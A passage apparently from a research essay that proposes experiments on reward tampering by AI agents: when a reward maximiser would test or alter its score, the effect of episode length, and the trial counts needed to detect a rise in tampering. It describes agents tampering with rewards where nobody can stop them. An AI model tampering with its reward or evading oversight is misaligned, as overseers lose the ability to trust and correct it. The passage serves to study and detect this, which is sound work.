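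| A clear statement that people would object | Tampering continues where nobody can stop it | Little effect | Any tampering stops |

The second row is the most useful because the theory gives a number to check. With the figures from the camera example, a reward maximiser should leave the score alone in jobs of 100 steps and test it in jobs of 1,000. If the experimenter doubles what the agent loses by testing, the break-even job length should also double. An agent acting from habit would be unlikely to match these predictions so closely. The experimenter would have to tell the agent the odds and losses involved, or measure what it believes about them. Otherwise, an agent with a wrong belief could look like one with a different goal.

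The experiment should also compare models trained on short episodes with models trained on long ones, giving both the same total amount of training. If tampering increased only in the models trained on long episodes, long horizons would be the likely cause, and developers would have a reason to avoid them. If it increased equally in both, the objection that episodic training keeps reward working as a signal would be much weaker.

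Detecting a rise in tampering from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100 independent trials at each stage. If the agents can exchange messages, one agent's discovery may spread to hundreds of trials, and the whole set may provide little more evidence than a single observation.
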